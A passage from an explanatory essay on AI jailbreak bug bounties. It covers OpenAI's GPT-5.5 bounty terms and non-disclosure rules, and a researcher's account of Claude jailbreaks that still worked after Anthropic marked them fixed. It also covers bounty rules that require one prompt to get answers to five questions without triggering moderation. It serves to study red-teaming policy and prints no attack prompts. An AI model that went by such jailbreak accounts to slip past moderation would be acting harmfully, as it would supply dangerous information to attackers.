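OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that produces dangerous biological information, since publishing it could help attackers before OpenAI fixed the flaw. But a participant who suspected that the same jailbreak worked on Claude would need OpenAI's permission to warn Anthropic.

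The delay can last years, as in the earlier example of a jailbreak that worked on three developers' models. A bounty that helps one developer find the flaw doesn't shorten the wait for the other two while the finding stays secret.

A better agreement would let finders warn other affected developers in confidence. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for grading jailbreaks. This would help them agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but someone would still have to tell them about it.

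Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer has fixed a flaw. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report of an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a researcher who told Anthropic about two jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic marked them "resolved", but when the researcher retried one with the same prompts a few days before the company's stock market flotation, it worked. The researcher also accuses Anthropic of ignoring further reports. This is one person's account, but it became public because the researcher was free to tell it. A participant in OpenAI's programme who noticed the same thing would probably have to keep quiet.

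Non-disclosure agreements may put off academics as well, because a doctoral student can't base a thesis on results they aren't allowed to publish. The bounty removes academics' fear of a ban, but it also keeps them from publishing, which for many is the main reward.

### An attacker may need only one answer

An attacker may not need the kind of jailbreak that earns the largest reward. To win the full reward for GPT-5.5, a single prompt had to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. An attacker might need only one of the answers, could use a different prompt for each question, and might not mind losing the account afterwards.

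OpenAI's earlier terms came closer to this, offering $10,000 in 2025 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms leave rewards for partial successes to OpenAI's discretion, so someone with a prompt that works on only one question can't know whether OpenAI will pay for it.

Fixed questions do make it easier to settle whether a jailbreak worked. When Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that people had bypassed the model's restrictions, Anthropic disputed the evidence. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The two sides could have settled much of this dispute by agreeing on the questions beforehand.

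Reports of misuse that involves no jailbreak are harder to reward. For example, nobody could have won OpenAI's biology prize by reporting the dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers part of this gap, since reports of ways to evade bans could help the company against account resellers. But bounty hunters who report an unusual way to misuse a model still have to do the work before they learn whether OpenAI will pay for it.

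### Figures that would show who was first

Anthropic has published how many people took part in some of its tests, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. To show that a bounty found flaws before attackers did, a developer would also have to search its records for each reported jailbreak, both before and after the report. Suppose a bounty brings in 40 jailbreaks in a year, and the search gives these invented results:

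| What the records show | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Attackers used it before the report | 10 |
| Attackers first tried it after the report | 6 |
| No sign that attackers ever tried it | 24 |

The six jailbreaks that attackers tried only after hunters had reported them are the best evidence for the bounty. Attackers evidently could find these jailbreaks, and the hunters seem to have found them first. The developer should count only attempts made before anyone published the method, since attackers might otherwise have copied it. It should also leave out any jailbreak that its own staff or automated tests had already found.

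Attackers might never have found the other 24 flaws, in which case the bounty prevented little harm, or might have used them without the developer noticing. The count of ten flaws that attackers used before the report would probably be too low, because the developer may no longer have the older conversations.
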